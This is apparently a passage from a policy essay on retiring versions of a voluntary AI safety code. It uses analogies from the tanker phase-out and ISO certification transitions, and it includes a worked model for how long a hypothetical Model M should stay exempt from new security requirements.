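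Large tanker spills fell from about eight a year in the 1990s to about two a year in the 2010s. The phase-out of single-hull tankers was not the only cause, because the number had been falling since the 1970s as navigation and inspections improved. But in a 2011 analysis of accidents in US waters, Yip, Talley and Jin found that double hulls reduced the average size of a tanker spill by 62%.

Oil & Gas Journal's *Single-hull phaseout accelerated in IMO compromise* cited a forecast that owners would scrap very large tankers with a total capacity of more than 41 million tons between 2006 and 2010. But the phase-out also led some owners to convert their tankers to carry iron ore, which the double-hull rule did not cover. The Stellar Daisy's exemption as an oil tanker had ended, but its old structure remained in use as an ore carrier until the ship sank in the South Atlantic in 2017, killing 22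 of its 24 crew.

### How standards bodies retire an old edition

Retiring an old version requires a different procedure, since each party has to move to a new text or give up its status. Organisations that publish certification standards routinely retire old versions this way. For example, the International Organization for Standardization publishes ISO 9001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages quality. A company hires an independent certification body to audit it, and many customers buy only from certified suppliers.

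ISO announced 16 September 2026 as the publication date of the latest edition of ISO 9001, according to NSF's *ISO 9001:2026 Published on September 16, 2026*. Companies certified under the 2015 edition have three years to pass an audit against the new one. DNV's *ISO 9001 revision* notes that their old certificates will be invalid after 30 September 2029. Global ACI, the international accreditation authority, made this transition mandatory, so a company cannot avoid it by finding a certifier that still offers the 2015 edition.

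Standards bodies can close an old edition to newcomers before they close it to existing users. IAF (2023) set a 36-month transition to the 2022 edition of the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001. Halfway through, certification bodies had to stop issuing new certificates under the previous edition, but companies that already held one could keep it until the transition ended.

A three-year transition is convenient because certificates usually last that long, so each company can change editions at its regular renewal audit. It is also generous for this revision of ISO 9001, which ANSI's *ISO 9001:2026* describes as mainly editorial improvements and clarifications. If an AI code allowed three years, signatories could still be on version 1 long after the models it was written for became obsolete.

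A company that refuses the new edition can go on managing quality as before, but it can no longer claim to be certified. Losing that claim puts pressure on the company because customers ask for the certificate. Few customers ask whether an AI developer has signed a particular safety code, so retiring version 1 would put less pressure on Firm A unless regulators or large buyers began to require version 2.

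### Choosing between a date and a capability threshold

Anyone can check whether a sunset date has passed, but choosing the date is difficult when AI capabilities change within months. The business groups that Starks quoted warned that AI can already find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed". Exempting Model M from version 2's security requirement could therefore become more dangerous over time, even if the model itself stayed the same.

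Suppose it would cost *R* to bring Model M's security up to version 2. The weaker security causes expected harm of *h* in the first month, and the monthly harm doubles every *d* months. After *L* months, the total harm is approximately

*h* × (*d* / 0.693) × (2^(*L*/*d*) − 1)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The exemption stops being worthwhile when this total reaches *R*. If *R* is $10 million and *h* is $500,000, the longest worthwhile exemption depends heavily on how fast the danger grows.

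| Monthly harm doubles every | Longest worthwhile exemption |
|---|---|
| Never | 20 months |
| 12 months | 13.3 months |
| 6 months | 10.4 months |
| 3 months | 7.5 months |

This assumes that Firm A deletes Model M when the exemption ends. If Firm A would have to upgrade the security then anyway, the exemption only postpones spending the $10 million, and an even shorter exemption is justified. The harm could also shrink as defences improve, in which case a fixed date might come too early.

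Tying the end of an exemption to a capability threshold lets the end date adapt to the speed of progress. The exemption could end, for example, when an evaluator finds that available AI tools can break through Model M's existing security. But somebody has to run that test, and Firm A would have a reason to delay it or dispute the result. Anthropic's experience with biology tests shows that even an honest developer may be unable to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The White House commitments show what can happen when nobody is responsible for deciding.

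Drafters can combine a date with a threshold, but they should do so differently for exemptions and commitments. An exemption should end at whichever comes first, so that an inconclusive test can't prolong it past the date. If a commitment reaches its date before a replacement is in force, it should continue until one is, because otherwise a stalled negotiation could end it. The EU used only a date for older general-purpose models, whose exemption ends in August 2027 however capable AI has become by then.

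The parties may still need to extend an exemption if, say, new servers arrive late. A 2025 US executive order on energy regulation offers one model, although its purpose was to remove old rules. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) reports that agencies can postpone a regulation's expiry as often as appropriate, by up to five years each time, but must first invite public comments on the regulation's costs and benefits. For an AI exemption, the limit on each extension might be three months. *The Case for Contingent Regulatory Sunsets* (Manns, 2025) proposes that inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US agencies, carry out such reviews. An outside evaluator could do the same for Model M.

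### End dates in Firm A's code

If version 1 expired as a whole at the end of 2028, Firm A could refuse to support its renewal unless the others dropped outside testing. To prevent this, the code could let any group of willing signatories renew version 1 among themselves. It could also keep version 1 in force until the signatories had adopted a replacement, with a review every six months in the meantime.

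Some duties should continue even if the code lapses. Companies that shared information before the US cybersecurity law lapsed kept their protection for that information, according to a former official quoted by MeriTalk. Similarly, version 1 could require Firm A to protect Model M's weights until it deletes them, whether or not it is still a signatory. This promise would be hard to enforce without a contract or law, but Firm A could not claim that it had expired.

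The signatories might exempt Model M from the new security requirement for six months, or less if the evaluator finds that the danger has grown. They could agree in advance that a serious theft at any developer would trigger an immediate review, instead of negotiating a new schedule after each accident as the IMO did. The end date should also apply if Firm A stops selling Model M but keeps it for internal research. Otherwise, Firm A could avoid the rule much as shipowners did by converting their tankers.

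Version 1 could close first to new signatories and twelve months later to Firm A. Firm A would then have to move to a newer version or lose its status as a signatory. If the other signatories believe that Firm A would respond by abandoning its precautions, they can extend the twelve months, but they should have to vote for each extension and publish their reasons.
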